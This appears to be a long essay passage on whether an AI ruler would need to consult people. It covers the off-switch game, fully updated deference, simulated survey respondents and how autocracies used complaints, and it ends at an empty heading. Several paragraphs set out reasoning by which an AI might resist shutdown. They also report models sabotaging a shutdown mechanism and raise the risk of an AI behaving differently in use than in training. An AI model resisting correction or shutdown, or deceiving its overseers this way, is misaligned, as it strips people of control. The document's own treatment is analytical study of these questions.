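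When communication is partial, more information or communication does not reliably lead an AI to ask more. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which an AI that always waits for permission almost never waits once it can send one more kind of message. In another example, the AI's best policy is to ask a woman less often after she learns more about her own computer. However, more information or communication never lowers the average payoff if both sides choose the best policies.

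Garber and colleagues add that the payoffs in such a game may leave out things a person cares about. If the woman minds an AI running code on her computer without permission, the payoff of 7/4 overstates how well she does. A ruler who counts only health and income could likewise overstate the welfare of people who also want a say.

### When the AI has learned all it can

The off-switch game lasts one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended.

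Suppose an AI thinks that people want one of three things, each equally likely. It starts on the first, and people rush to switch it off, so it concludes that they want the second or the third. Pursuing the right one would be worth 100 to them and pursuing the wrong one nothing, while they would achieve 60 without the AI's help. Guessing is worth 50 on average, so the AI should let them switch it off. But if it can stay on, watch them until it knows which of the two they want, and then pursue that, it can expect to achieve nearly 100 for them. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off now.

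In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour, so it asks. People truthfully answer "red", and the AI kills them all and makes red paperclips. The AI acted on the answer, but nobody had a chance to say they didn't want paperclips. Less extreme consultations can have the same gap. The canal authority at the Río Indio lets families choose between house designs, but not whether the reservoir is built.

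Russell replied to Alexander that the paperclip AI is certain that people want paperclips of some colour, which is false. A sensible designer would not give an AI starting beliefs that ruled out the truth. Russell added that if an AI's final beliefs about what people want were only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9 percent of what was achievable, they would probably still be much better off than without its help.

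Yudkowsky answered that every method anyone can specify for learning what people want would end up far from the truth, and that an AI acting on the result would destroy everything people value. A perfect method would produce an AI that served people well but still would not let them correct it. Alexander concluded that the dispute depends on whether an AI could end up with a mistaken view of people's preferences that nobody could correct.

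If the AI's beliefs are accurate, its refusal to defer need not hurt anyone's welfare, because it knows what people want and is better at providing it. Switching it off would be their mistake. The problem of fully updated deference then comes down to giving the AI good starting beliefs and a good way of learning. But researchers might get those things wrong, which is why they wanted AI systems to accept correction. The AI's uncertainty offers some protection while it is still learning, which could take a long time, but not afterwards.

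A ruler's starting beliefs determine whether objections can change its mind. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its policy is doing serious harm, and that people are three times as likely to object if it is. Thirteen independent objections in a row would make serious harm more likely than not, since 3¹³ is about 1.6 million. If the ruler had started with a probability of zero, no number of objections would make any difference, and it would have to explain them all as mistakes, lies or rumours.

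A small probability of having overlooked something may not be enough to keep an AI consulting its overseer. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025), Jeremy Gillen discusses an AI that consults an overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more. As the AI learns, the overseer eventually becomes irrelevant. Gillen argues that lasting deference requires an AI to keep doubting parts of its own reasoning as it becomes more confident about most other things. He thinks this is possible in principle but would be very hard to build into a realistic AI.

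People's lives also change, so a ruler may never finish learning about them. Suppose a home-care service does 10 units of good a year for each person it suits and 30 units of harm a year to each person it doesn't. It suits everyone at first, but each year it stops suiting 2 percent of people because their needs change. Asking everyone uses resources worth 1 unit per person. After one year, asking would prevent an expected harm of only 0.6 units per person, but after two years it would prevent about 1.2, so it would be worthwhile. If an AI could spot half of the changes without asking, asking would not be worthwhile until the fourth year. In this example, an AI that knows more about people still gains by asking them, but needs to ask less often.

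### Making an AI obey a "no"

Several recent proposals would make AI systems obey people directly instead of relying on uncertainty to make them do so. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving an instruction to shut down "lexical priority", which means that no benefit can outweigh it. In the hotel example with 2 percent of answers wrong, this Rob would accept Alice's "no" even though it expected the booking to be worth 2.8 to her. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of reward functions is enough to make an AI accept correction in an adapted version of the game that Garber and colleagues studied. These include a penalty meant to keep the off switch working.

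*The Veto Variable* summarises another approach, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who would design an AI to have no preference between being switched off sooner and being switched off later. The AI would then have no reason to resist, even if it were completely certain of what people wanted.

It can be hard to make an AI obey. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which leading AI models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models tested resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put the instructions that should take precedence.

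If these designs worked, an AI would stop when people told it to, even if their objection was mistaken or it learned nothing from them. A designer who accepts this must either think that people have a right to refuse or trust the AI's judgement less than the AI does. An AI that cared only about welfare and was confident in its own judgement would have no reason to choose such a design for itself.

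## Predicting what people would say instead of asking them

Premise 4 of the informational argument also requires that the decision-maker has no easier way to get the same information. A ruler with a good enough model of its people might predict their answers instead of asking. Researchers already try this with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They describe a person to the model and have it answer a survey as that person would, a method they call "silicon sampling". For example, *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) used simulated adults to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy.

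### A dispute about whether a committee has to meet

In a forum post about their paper *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Bridgers, Jain and colleagues proposed combining human and AI judgement to oversee AI systems that surpass people in some areas, for instance by giving human raters an AI assistant that points out flaws in another AI's work. A commenter, addressed as Charlie in the replies, doubted that people are always right about their own values, since they give different answers in different contexts. Charlie also expected AI to become smart enough to predict what people would do in situations they had never faced.

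Sophie Bridgers replied for the group that people can misjudge what their values imply, but that an AI's action is by definition out of line with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. Charlie agreed that people are the source of information about human values, but not that they have to meet to provide it. A committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's verdict and treat it as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the AI doesn't need the real meeting, just as in fully updated deference an AI stops consulting people once it has learned enough.

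Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. Testing them takes some human input. If the AI passed, people could be less involved, but they would still have to check it from time to time, because values change and the AI might drift. An AI that predicted people perfectly could also deceive them, for example by behaving differently in use than in training.

Charlie thought that a predicted committee would be harder to manipulate than a real one. An AI cannot flatter people it never talks to, but it can exploit the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor wrongly reports acceptance for one in 100 of the plans people would reject. An AI that tries 1,000 such plans will find about ten that pass. People should therefore check the plans the AI chooses, since the predictor may be much less accurate about those than about plans in general.

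### Familiar and new questions

In the best-known simulation of real individuals, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then simulated each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The first version, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, was 85 percent as accurate at predicting these answers as the people were at repeating them two weeks later.

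Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulation with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and given it people's answers to other survey questions as well as their interviews. It now predicts a person's answer correctly 72.8 percent of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 59.3 percent of the time, and people repeat their own answers 79.5 percent of the time, so the model closes about two-thirds of the gap between those figures. But in games played for real money, it predicted people's choices no better than guessing the average choice would have. Park and colleagues, three of whom co-founded a company that develops such simulations, do not claim that simulated people can replace real ones.

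Models have done worse on unfamiliar questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", simulations of particular people who had already answered more than 500 questions, in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, but the same model scored 0.734 when it knew nothing about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1, which is older than Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models might do better, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the results.

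The polling firm Verasight, which has a commercial interest in human respondents, found a similar contrast. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, the AI estimates came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, by Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), tested whether models could use 28 of a Taiwanese voter's survey answers to predict others. The best model was right 52 percent of the time, against 47 percent for guessing the most common answer. The models averaged 67 percent accuracy on which party would best improve welfare, but 23 percent on independence or unification with China, the main division in Taiwanese politics. That question was harder because it had eleven possible answers, but a conventional statistical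 model trained on other voters still got 56 percent right.

Predictions are more accurate when only the totals matter. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model small enough to run on a laptop predicted how a population's answers to new questions would divide among the options. On average, the prediction put about 5 percent of answers under the wrong option. A ruler could therefore find it fairly easy to predict how many people would accept a measure without knowing who would object.

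Peng and colleagues found that the twins gave answers more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the real people did, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. An AI government that relied on such twins might overestimate how willing people are to have AI make decisions about them.

### Minorities and unusual combinations of views

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that digital twins were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also tended to exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes research in Singapore in which simulation worked better for young, male, Chinese and Christian people than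 for Malays aged 35 to 44.

Predictions are less accurate for some groups partly because researchers often tell the model little about each person. When Park and colleagues supplied only demographic details, accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the political groups the model predicted best and worst. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced the gap to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. But this required questioning each person for more than two hours, so prediction saves effort only if a ruler can reuse the answers for many decisions.

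Simulated people are also too alike. The twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues studied. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked at whole sets of answers. They matched each real person with the most similar simulated one and compared the difference between the two with the usual difference between similar real people, focusing on the people with the poorest matches. A score of 1 would mean the simulation represented these people as well as another real sample would. On an American survey of values, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28.

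Drawing each answer separately, in proportion to how often real people gave it, scored 1.16. This method doesn't account for how one person's views fit together, yet it did better than the models, though some stronger models came close to it or beat it. A simulation might get the total for each opinion right and still include no one like a farmer who votes with the government, distrusts its engineers and objects to the dam on religious grounds.

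### Patients who cannot answer

When a patient cannot communicate and has left no instructions, doctors have to guess what the patient would say. They often ask someone who knows the patient, but estranged relatives and court-appointed surrogates often predict the patient's choices no better than chance, according to *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments, then infer a patient's likely choice from characteristics such as age, education and religion.

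Critics objected to predicting a patient's preferences from those of others of the same age or race, because a decision about a patient should reflect that person's own values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed training a language model (a "P4") on the patient's own data. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes the objection in its title and proposes a different AI tool. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* replies that some of the criticisms have weight but do not rule out developing a predictor.

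The objection about the patient's own values is mainly about permission. Even an impersonal prediction, based on age and religion, could be good evidence if it were accurate. The case for predictors is also stronger in hospitals than in government. A predictor for an unconscious patient only has to be more accurate than a relative's guess, whereas the alternative to a ruler's predictor is asking people who can speak for themselves.

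### Predicting how people would fare

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* contrasts two standards for making a patient's choices. "Substituted judgment" means choosing what the patient would have chosen, while "best interests" means choosing what would be best for the patient's wellbeing. A woman might refuse an expensive treatment to spare her children the cost. Even a perfect prediction of her refusal would not show that she was better off without the treatment.

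Predicted answers can be no better a guide to welfare than the answers themselves. In the earlier example, 80 percent of the people the measure helped accepted it, as did 40 percent of those it harmed. Acceptance therefore meant a 67 percent chance of benefit, and an objection meant a 75 percent chance of harm. Suppose a ruler instead predicts each answer, and is right for 73 percent of those who would accept and 73 percent of those who would object. The ruler will predict acceptance for 63.8 percent of the people helped (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27) and 45.4 percent of those harmed. A predicted acceptance then means only a 58 percent chance of benefit, and a predicted objection a 60 percent chance of harm.

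A ruler might do better to predict how a resettlement would affect people's welfare than to predict their opinion of it. It could learn from earlier resettlements how moving affects health, income and friendships, but it would need to know how those moves turned out. Medical and financial records could supply some of this, but the ruler would probably have to ask people whether they were lonely or felt at home. Predicting welfare therefore reduces the need to ask people what they think of a plan beforehand more than it reduces the need to ask how they are doing afterwards.

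### Views that people form by talking

Sometimes people have no settled answer to predict. A person who has never thought about a reservoir may have no view until somebody asks, and may change it after hearing from a neighbour. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, contrast ordinary polls, which record instant reactions, with deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced. In a deliberative poll, the organisers ask a representative group for its views, give the group information and time to discuss it, then ask again.

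An AI could in principle predict the discussion as well, but it would have to know which discussion to predict, because the result might depend on who attended, what they read and how the chair put the question. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a people has no collective will independent of the procedures for expressing it. If they are right, a perfect predictor would give a different answer for each procedure, and somebody would still have to decide which one counted. Charlie similarly observed that an individual's conclusions can depend on their reading list, but concluded that AI should learn an account of human values that allows for such inconsistency.

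Discussion can also reveal facts the predictor lacks. Someone might learn at a meeting that three other families draw water from the same spring, and realise that the spring will not supply them all in the new village. A predictor could account for this only if its data already included who used the spring.

### How much asking remains

In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), which Revel and Pénigaud discuss, a computer that knows nearly everything interviews one voter and then decides who will run the country. A real ruler would have to interview more than one person to check its predictions, but not necessarily many more.

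Suppose it predicts that 70 percent of people will accept a measure, and the true figure is 60 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of noticing an error this large, and no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the prediction is right. The number of randomly chosen people it has to ask is

*n* = [(1.96√(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 172.

The formula does not include population size, so about 170 people are enough for a city or for the whole world, though slightly fewer would do in a place as small as the Río Indio valley. Smaller errors take more people to detect. The ruler would have to ask 676 people if true acceptance were 65 percent, and about 16,600 if it were 69 percent.

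Simulating more people would not help, because their answers would repeat the same error. If a model predicts 60 percent acceptance when the truth is 40 percent, 10,000 simulated answers will give a margin of error of one percentage point around the wrong figure. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) therefore limits the number of simulated answers to the largest for which the margin of error still usually includes the real result on similar past questions. This method still requires real people's answers to those past questions. Peng and colleagues estimate that their twins' averages are about as inaccurate as the average from asking ten people at random.

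Current predictions would also do little to reduce the number of people the audit needs. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that digital twins can reduce the number of real people in an experiment by at most a share of *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between real and predicted answers among people in the same condition. Across twelve experiments, the median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. An audit of 172 people would still need about 160 at the highest correlation and all 172 at the median. In one experiment, the twins reproduced the average effect well (0.94 against 0.76 in people) but gave almost no information about which individuals differed from the average.

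A ruler could use such audits widely without asking any one person often. If an AI government made 1,000 important decisions a year in a country with ten million adults, and asked 172 adults about each, an adult would answer on average about once every 58 years. If checking a few predictions is enough to show that the rest are sound, asking everyone else adds little information, so the informational argument may support small audits but not mass participation.

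### The case for asking more people

An audit of the total can miss a small group that a measure harms badly. About 2,000 people live in the valley that the Río Indio reservoir would flood, while two million drink from the canal's existing lakes. A random sample of 172 from the two groups together would have an 84 percent chance of including nobody from the valley. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one valley resident, the ruler would have to ask about 3,000 people. It could sample the valley separately because it already knows that the valley will flood, but it might not think to sample people whose harm it has not foreseen.

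Auditing 172 people in each of 50 groups would take 8,600 people and, even if every prediction were right, would produce two or three false alarms on average. Reducing the chance of even one false alarm to about 5 percent would take about 370 people per group, or 18,500 in all.

A predictor can get the overall acceptance rate right and still be wrong about many individuals. Suppose that 70 percent of people accept, and the predictor picks 70 percent of people at random and predicts that they will accept. Its prediction will be wrong for 42 percent of people, and it will predict acceptance for 70 percent of those who object. An audit should therefore compare each person's answer with the prediction for that person.

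Finding a random sample is hard too. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) used a panel of randomly selected adults, but its cumulative response rate was only 3 percent, counting people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Suppose that 60 percent of a population accepts a measure, and that 3.5 percent of those who accept it answer the survey but only 2.25 percent of those who object do. The survey will then find 70 percent acceptance, however many people the ruler contacts, and a mistaken prediction of 70 percent will seem to be confirmed. It is easier to recruit people for online polls that anyone can join, but *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found no single method that reliably removed fake respondents.

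The most serious limitation of an audit is that it covers only the questions a ruler thinks to ask. The women in the Indian and Nepalese forestry groups knew that the firewood bans had left them searching for hours, but a survey about whether the forest was recovering would not have revealed this. A ruler that let people complain about anything at any time could learn of harms it had not imagined. Everyone would need this opportunity, even if most people might never use it, because the ruler would not know in advance who had something to report.

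Wide participation may also make the audits more informative. If people hardly ever discuss public decisions, the 172 people the ruler happens to ask may have only instant reactions. The ruler could brief them first, but then it would be choosing what they hear.

AI could make it cheaper to ask everyone. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. At that rate, an audit of 172 people would cost about $10,000, and interviewing a million people would cost $60 million and take two million hours of their time. But when the researchers gave the model a random fifth of each interview, its accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so much shorter interviews might work nearly as well. A ruler that could talk to everyone for half an hour would have less reason to settle for a small sample, especially if people could use the conversation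 to raise problems the ruler had not asked about.

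## What unelected rulers do with public complaints

Premise 5 of the informational argument is that the decision-maker wants people to fare well and acts on what it learns. Many rulers who never faced a real election have worked hard to find out what people were complaining about. They may have wanted to know how people were living, but also to spot a revolt early or catch corrupt officials. A ruler that didn't fear revolt or need to check on officials would read complaints only if it cared how people were living.

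No ruler in history has been free of both the need for people's work and the fear of unrest. The governments discussed here all faced both pressures, so their records can only suggest how much of their interest in complaints would remain without those pressures.

### China's famine and the cost of not hearing

Between 1959 and 1961, China suffered the deadliest famine in history. Amartya Sen contrasted China with India, which was also poor but had no major famine after independence in 1947. Indian newspapers reported food shortages, and opposition parties used the reports against governments that had to win elections. China had no free press or opposition, and Sen thought their absence misled the government itself, which believed its officials' inflated harvest figures.

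India did much worse at preventing slower harm. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's whole famine about every eight years. The press reports famines, but it usually doesn't report a child's death from ordinary malnutrition.

Sen's comparison does not separate information from leverage, because Indian newspapers both informed the government and threatened it. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) cite estimates of 16.5 million, 30 million and 45 million deaths, nearly all in the countryside. The 1959 harvest was about 15 percent smaller per person than the one before, yet the state took a larger share of it. They calculate that the countryside still kept about 2,300 calories per person per day, while people needed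 about 800 to stay alive and about 1,900 for heavy work and healthy growth. That was enough food to prevent mass starvation if it had reached everyone.

In the famine years only, provinces that grew more food per person had higher death rates. Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. When a harvest failed, the state could not adjust the quota quickly.

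For example, two villages of the same size might each need 100 tons of grain to eat well. The state expects one to grow 200 tons and the other 120, so it sets quotas of 100 and 20. Both harvests then fall 20 percent short. The first village grows 160 tons, hands over 100 and keeps 60. The second grows 96, hands over 20 and keeps 76. The village with the better land goes hungrier, although the two together grow 256 tons and need only 200.

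Meng and colleagues estimate that this system accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. Other researchers emphasise the political zeal of provincial leaders, the government's priority on feeding cities, its grain exports, or waste in communal kitchens. These explanations are compatible, since each could account for some of the deaths. Officials exaggerated harvest figures at the time, so Meng and colleagues made their own estimates from weather, soil and land area. They also used the 1990 census to identify counties with unusually few survivors born around the famine, and found the same pattern.

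False reports and rigid quotas would defeat the informational argument in different ways. If officials lied about the harvest, the leaders could have learned the truth from villagers' honest complaints. But the leaders might have believed every complaint and still taken the grain if nobody could change the quotas in time. Officials also ran campaigns against hiding grain, so villagers who said they had none left risked sounding like hoarders.

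The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died. It then sent workers back to the villages, cut city rations and let households grow some of their own food. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. Its original policy had been to leave peasants enough food to work productively, so it had a selfish reason to keep them alive as well as any humane one. Afterwards it restricted reports of the famine, blamed the weather and corrupt officials, and let peasants punish local leaders. Meng and colleagues interpret this as an effort to keep peasants' support.

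### The complaints office in Sofia

Dimitrov reports in *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* (2013) that one in ten Bulgarian adults wrote a letter of complaint to the communist authorities in 1984. The party had set up the Information-Sociological Center in 1970 to study such letters, along with rumours and jokes. It produced weekly, monthly and yearly reports. At most 160 copies went to senior officials and editors, and some reports existed in a single copy for the country's leader, Todor Zhivkov. Researchers assumed the center's files were lost until about 2,000 of them turned up in a closet during repairs at the state archive, as Dimitrov recounts in *What the Party Wanted to Know* (2014).

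Most of the letters were about everyday problems. In 1984, about 14 percent concerned housing, 13 percent land and construction, 7 percent pensions, and another 14 percent bad treatment by the authorities, including corruption. People usually wrote after a local office had refused them something, and they wrote to an office one or two levels above it. Local officials would have preferred them to keep quiet, but the central government wanted the letters because it could use them to find out what local officials were doing wrong and order them to fix it.

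The leadership used complaints to find policies that were not working, to track corruption and to monitor public trust. A single letter about a flat could help with all three, because the family described how it was living, accused a housing official, and showed by writing that it still thought complaining to the government was worthwhile.

Dimitrov argues that communist leaders paid attention to such letters because ignoring them was dangerous. On this account, people stayed quiet as long as the state gave them jobs, housing and affordable goods. In Poland, higher meat prices and shortages had led to riots and then to protests that threatened the whole system. In 1981 the Soviet party leadership discussed a shortage of table salt after letters described stampedes in shops and small children begging for a pinch of it. The government took emergency measures, perhaps partly out of pity for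 the children, but its leaders also had reason to fear unrest.

One way to separate these motives is to look at people who were less able to cause trouble. Before 1989, complaints in China came overwhelmingly from cities. The state had promised lifelong jobs and generous benefits to urban workers but not to villagers, who were about four-fifths of the population. An official who measured need by counting letters would have thought that villagers needed little. Some villagers did complain. In 1987 a peasant in Henan province wrote to the premier, Zhao Ziyang, who called a special meeting about shortages of fertiliser and diesel, though he may have been as worried about the harvest as about the peasant.

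The treatment of ethnic minorities is harder to reconcile with the view that these governments listened out of concern for welfare. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), Dimitrov said that minorities in both Bulgaria and China sent few complaints, and that both governments resorted to repression and assimilation. People who fear a government because it treats them badly are unlikely to write to it, so it knows less about their problems than about other people's.

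Foreign pressure also limited how the Bulgarian government could treat its citizens, even where they had little leverage themselves. From the 1970s, Western demands about human rights pushed the government to replace some of its harsher methods with rewards for volunteer informants, according to the Wilson Center's *Ensuring Compliance*.

Dimitrov thinks complaints were better evidence of discontent than surveillance was. People who suspect they are being watched may pretend to support the government, whereas someone who asks for a flat wants one, though she may exaggerate how badly she needs it. Bulgaria's secret police collected jokes, and one surviving report covers people's dreams, but officials did not know how to interpret this material. In 2023 Dimitrov said China still needed human informants to interpret what its cameras and social media monitoring picked up. If AI can do this, a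 government will be able to learn a great deal about discontent without encouraging anyone to complain.

### When people stop writing

The Bulgarian Communist Party tried to make complaining worthwhile. After a decision by its leaders in 1977 and a new law in 1980, the share of complaints resolved in the complainant's favour rose from 20–30 percent to as much as 45 percent. By the early 1980s, about half of all complaints about corruption led to an official being punished.

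By 1988, the share of complaints that succeeded had fallen to 14.5 percent, and officials were much less likely to face punishment. The number of complaints fell by half between 1984 and 1988, as one would expect if people bother to complain only when they think it might work.

Bulgaria had severe shortages and regular power cuts, and opinion polls found that people thought their own lives were getting worse. Yet complaints were falling, so a government that treated them as a measure of hardship would have concluded that life was improving. Zhivkov understood the problem. In 1989 he told his chief of staff about a provincial leader who held a day for receiving the public, and nobody came. The leader wondered whether he had solved everyone's problems or people had stopped believing in him.

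The timing supports Dimitrov's view that poor replies drove people away, but does not prove it. Both declines happened in one country over the same few years, during an economic crisis. In 1987 and 1988 the government also loosened its control of the media and allowed independent organisations, so people who might once have written a letter could join a campaign instead.

Complaints in China also fell between 1984 and 1989, and protests followed. But nobody has figures for how many Chinese complaints succeeded. Dimitrov infers from the Bulgarian case that the success rate must have fallen too, so China cannot serve as a second test of the same idea. The decline may also have had another cause. In 1982, about 80 percent of complaints asked the government to put right wrongs done during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966 to 1976. By 1986, only 30 percent did. Some people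 may have stopped writing because the government had dealt with their cases, or because they had given up.

The Chinese leadership nevertheless took the decline in complaints as a warning. After the army crushed the protests of 1989, several of the most senior leaders called for prompt and detailed replies to complaints. By the 2000s people were making more than ten million complaints a year. From 2004 the number fell again while protests increased, but most protests were against local governments, and the central government remained secure.

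Zhivkov lost power even though his government listened to complaints. Dimitrov told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the Bulgarian government knew in great detail how unpopular it had become, but the failing economy left it without the money to do much about it. Premise 5 therefore requires rulers to have resources as well as good intentions, such as flats to give the families who wrote about housing in 1988.

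### A letter to 2,103 Chinese counties

An experiment can test how officials would have responded if the same person had written a different letter, which complaint files don't record. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu wrote to county governments across China through the public forums on their websites, using a common male name. The writer said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and were supporting a sick mother and a son at school. A neighbourhood committee had told him that he did not qualify for *dibao*, a cash benefit for poor households, and he asked the county for help.

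Each county was randomly assigned one of four versions. The first contained only the request. In the second, the writer added that people around him had the same problem and that they would work out what they could do together if the county could not help. In the third, he said he would have to report the matter to higher officials. In the fourth, he said he was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party.

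Pan and Xu, in *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens*, give a response rate of about 23 percent for the plain request in their data, but write in the text that about a third of counties replied. Both figures are correct. The researchers assigned a letter to all 2,869 counties, but found forums for only 2,227 and managed to post on 2,103. The lower figure is the share of all counties assigned the plain request that replied, while the higher one includes only counties where the researchers could post it.

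| Request | Counties assigned | Letters posted | Replies | Share of all assigned | Share of letters posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 717 | 519 | 166 | 23% | 32% |
| Threat to act with others | 717 | 525 | 221 | 31% | 42% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 717 | 531 | 215 | 30% | 40% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 718 | 528 | 190 | 26% | 36% |

The figures for letters that were posted are a better guide to how officials behave, because a county without a working forum had no chance to reply. By either measure, both threats clearly increased the number of replies. The effect of claiming party loyalty and the difference between the two threats were both small enough to be due to chance.

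When the letter writer hinted at acting with others, the share of letters that received a public reply rose from 21 to 32 percent. Threatening to tell officials' superiors produced a smaller rise, not clearly distinguishable from chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public reply is an efficient way to reassure many discontented people at once, whereas an official worried about his superiors would rather settle the matter quietly.

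### What the replies show about officials' motives

The 32 percent may not reflect goodwill alone, because the writer of the plain request could still protest or write to a higher office if the county ignored him, even though he made no threat. The experiment compared stated threats with unstated ones and had no group of people without leverage.

Officials also had reasons to reply that had nothing to do with this writer. The offices that run the forums typically send county leaders regular summaries of complaints, and superiors evaluate staff on how quickly and fully they handle requests. A clerk might answer a desperate letter because he feels sorry for the writer, because it is his job, or because an unanswered letter will count against him.

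Officials also reply to people who do not openly threaten them. Plain requests received about three-quarters as many replies per letter as those that hinted at collective action. Pan and Xu note that American state legislators answer only about 20 percent of messages from constituents on certain issues, and members of Congress about 40 percent. These figures come from different requests, so they do not show that Chinese counties are as responsive as American politicians, but they suggest that elections are not the only reason officials reply.

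A reply also fell far short of help. Of the 166 replies to the plain request, 91 gave useful information about how to get the benefit, 42 referred the writer to another office, and 33 put him off, for example by saying that he had left out his address. Only 18 percent of the plain requests posted therefore led to useful information. Because the writer was fictitious, the study could not test whether any county would have paid him. A county might have ignored him but helped a real family that came to its office, or sent him a kind reply but refused the claim.

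The threat to tell superiors worked because county officials expected their superiors to mind, but the experiment did not test why the superiors would mind. They might want poor families to get the benefits that the law promises, or they might want to avoid trouble. Testing premise 5 would require studying the people at the top, and no researcher can run an experiment that sends them letters from citizens with no power.

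### Oil wealth and press freedom

Like complaints, newspapers can inform a ruler of officials' failures, but newspapers also inform the public. During China's outbreak of the lung disease SARS, local authorities first received information in November 2002, but there was no real action until at least the end of March 2003. Some Beijing hospitals hid patients or moved them during visits from the World Health Organization. A free press could have exposed this, but it might also have embarrassed the leadership.

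*Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) models a ruler's choice between a free press and a secret service. The ruler needs officials to work hard so that the economy grows and tax revenue rises, but cannot see which of them are shirking. A free press would expose them, but it would also reveal when a policy failed because the ruler was incompetent, and people could then organise to remove the ruler. A secret service reports only to the ruler, but officials can bribe it to hide their failures.

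Oil makes the ruler less willing to take the risk. It brings in money whether or not officials do their jobs well, and a ruler who falls from power loses that money. In a simplified version, let tax revenue be 10 with a censored press and 13 with a free one, and let a free press add a 10 percent chance that the ruler falls and gets nothing. If *R* is the oil revenue, the ruler will allow a free press when

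0.9(13 + *R*) > 10 + *R*,

which is true if *R* is below 17. Without oil, the ruler can expect 11.7 with a free press and 10 without one. With oil revenue of 20, the figures are 29.7 and 30, so the ruler censors.

Egorov and colleagues found that the press was less free in countries with more oil. They compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries, such as culture, cannot explain the result. In an earlier version of the paper, *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* (2007), they estimated that a 10 percent increase in oil reserves lowered a country's media freedom score by 0.4 points. The effect was strongest in less democratic countries, and they found none in mature democracies.

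Another explanation for the same evidence is that a ruler with oil money might pay people to put up with censorship. Egorov and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for national income, the size of government and inequality, and the link between oil and censorship remained. They also found that governments worked better where the press was freer, as their model requires. But these checks are indirect, since nobody can observe what a ruler would have allowed without oil. They also mention that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev allowed more open debate soon after the oil price collapsed in 1986. This fits the model, but the Chernobyl nuclear disaster that same year was another reason to want honest reports.

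The Chinese experiment also supports one part of the theory, that citizens can help an unelected government monitor its staff. County officials replied more often when a citizen threatened to report them to their superiors. But the experiment did not vary how rich the government was, so it provides no evidence about the effect of oil wealth.

### From oil revenue to AI revenue

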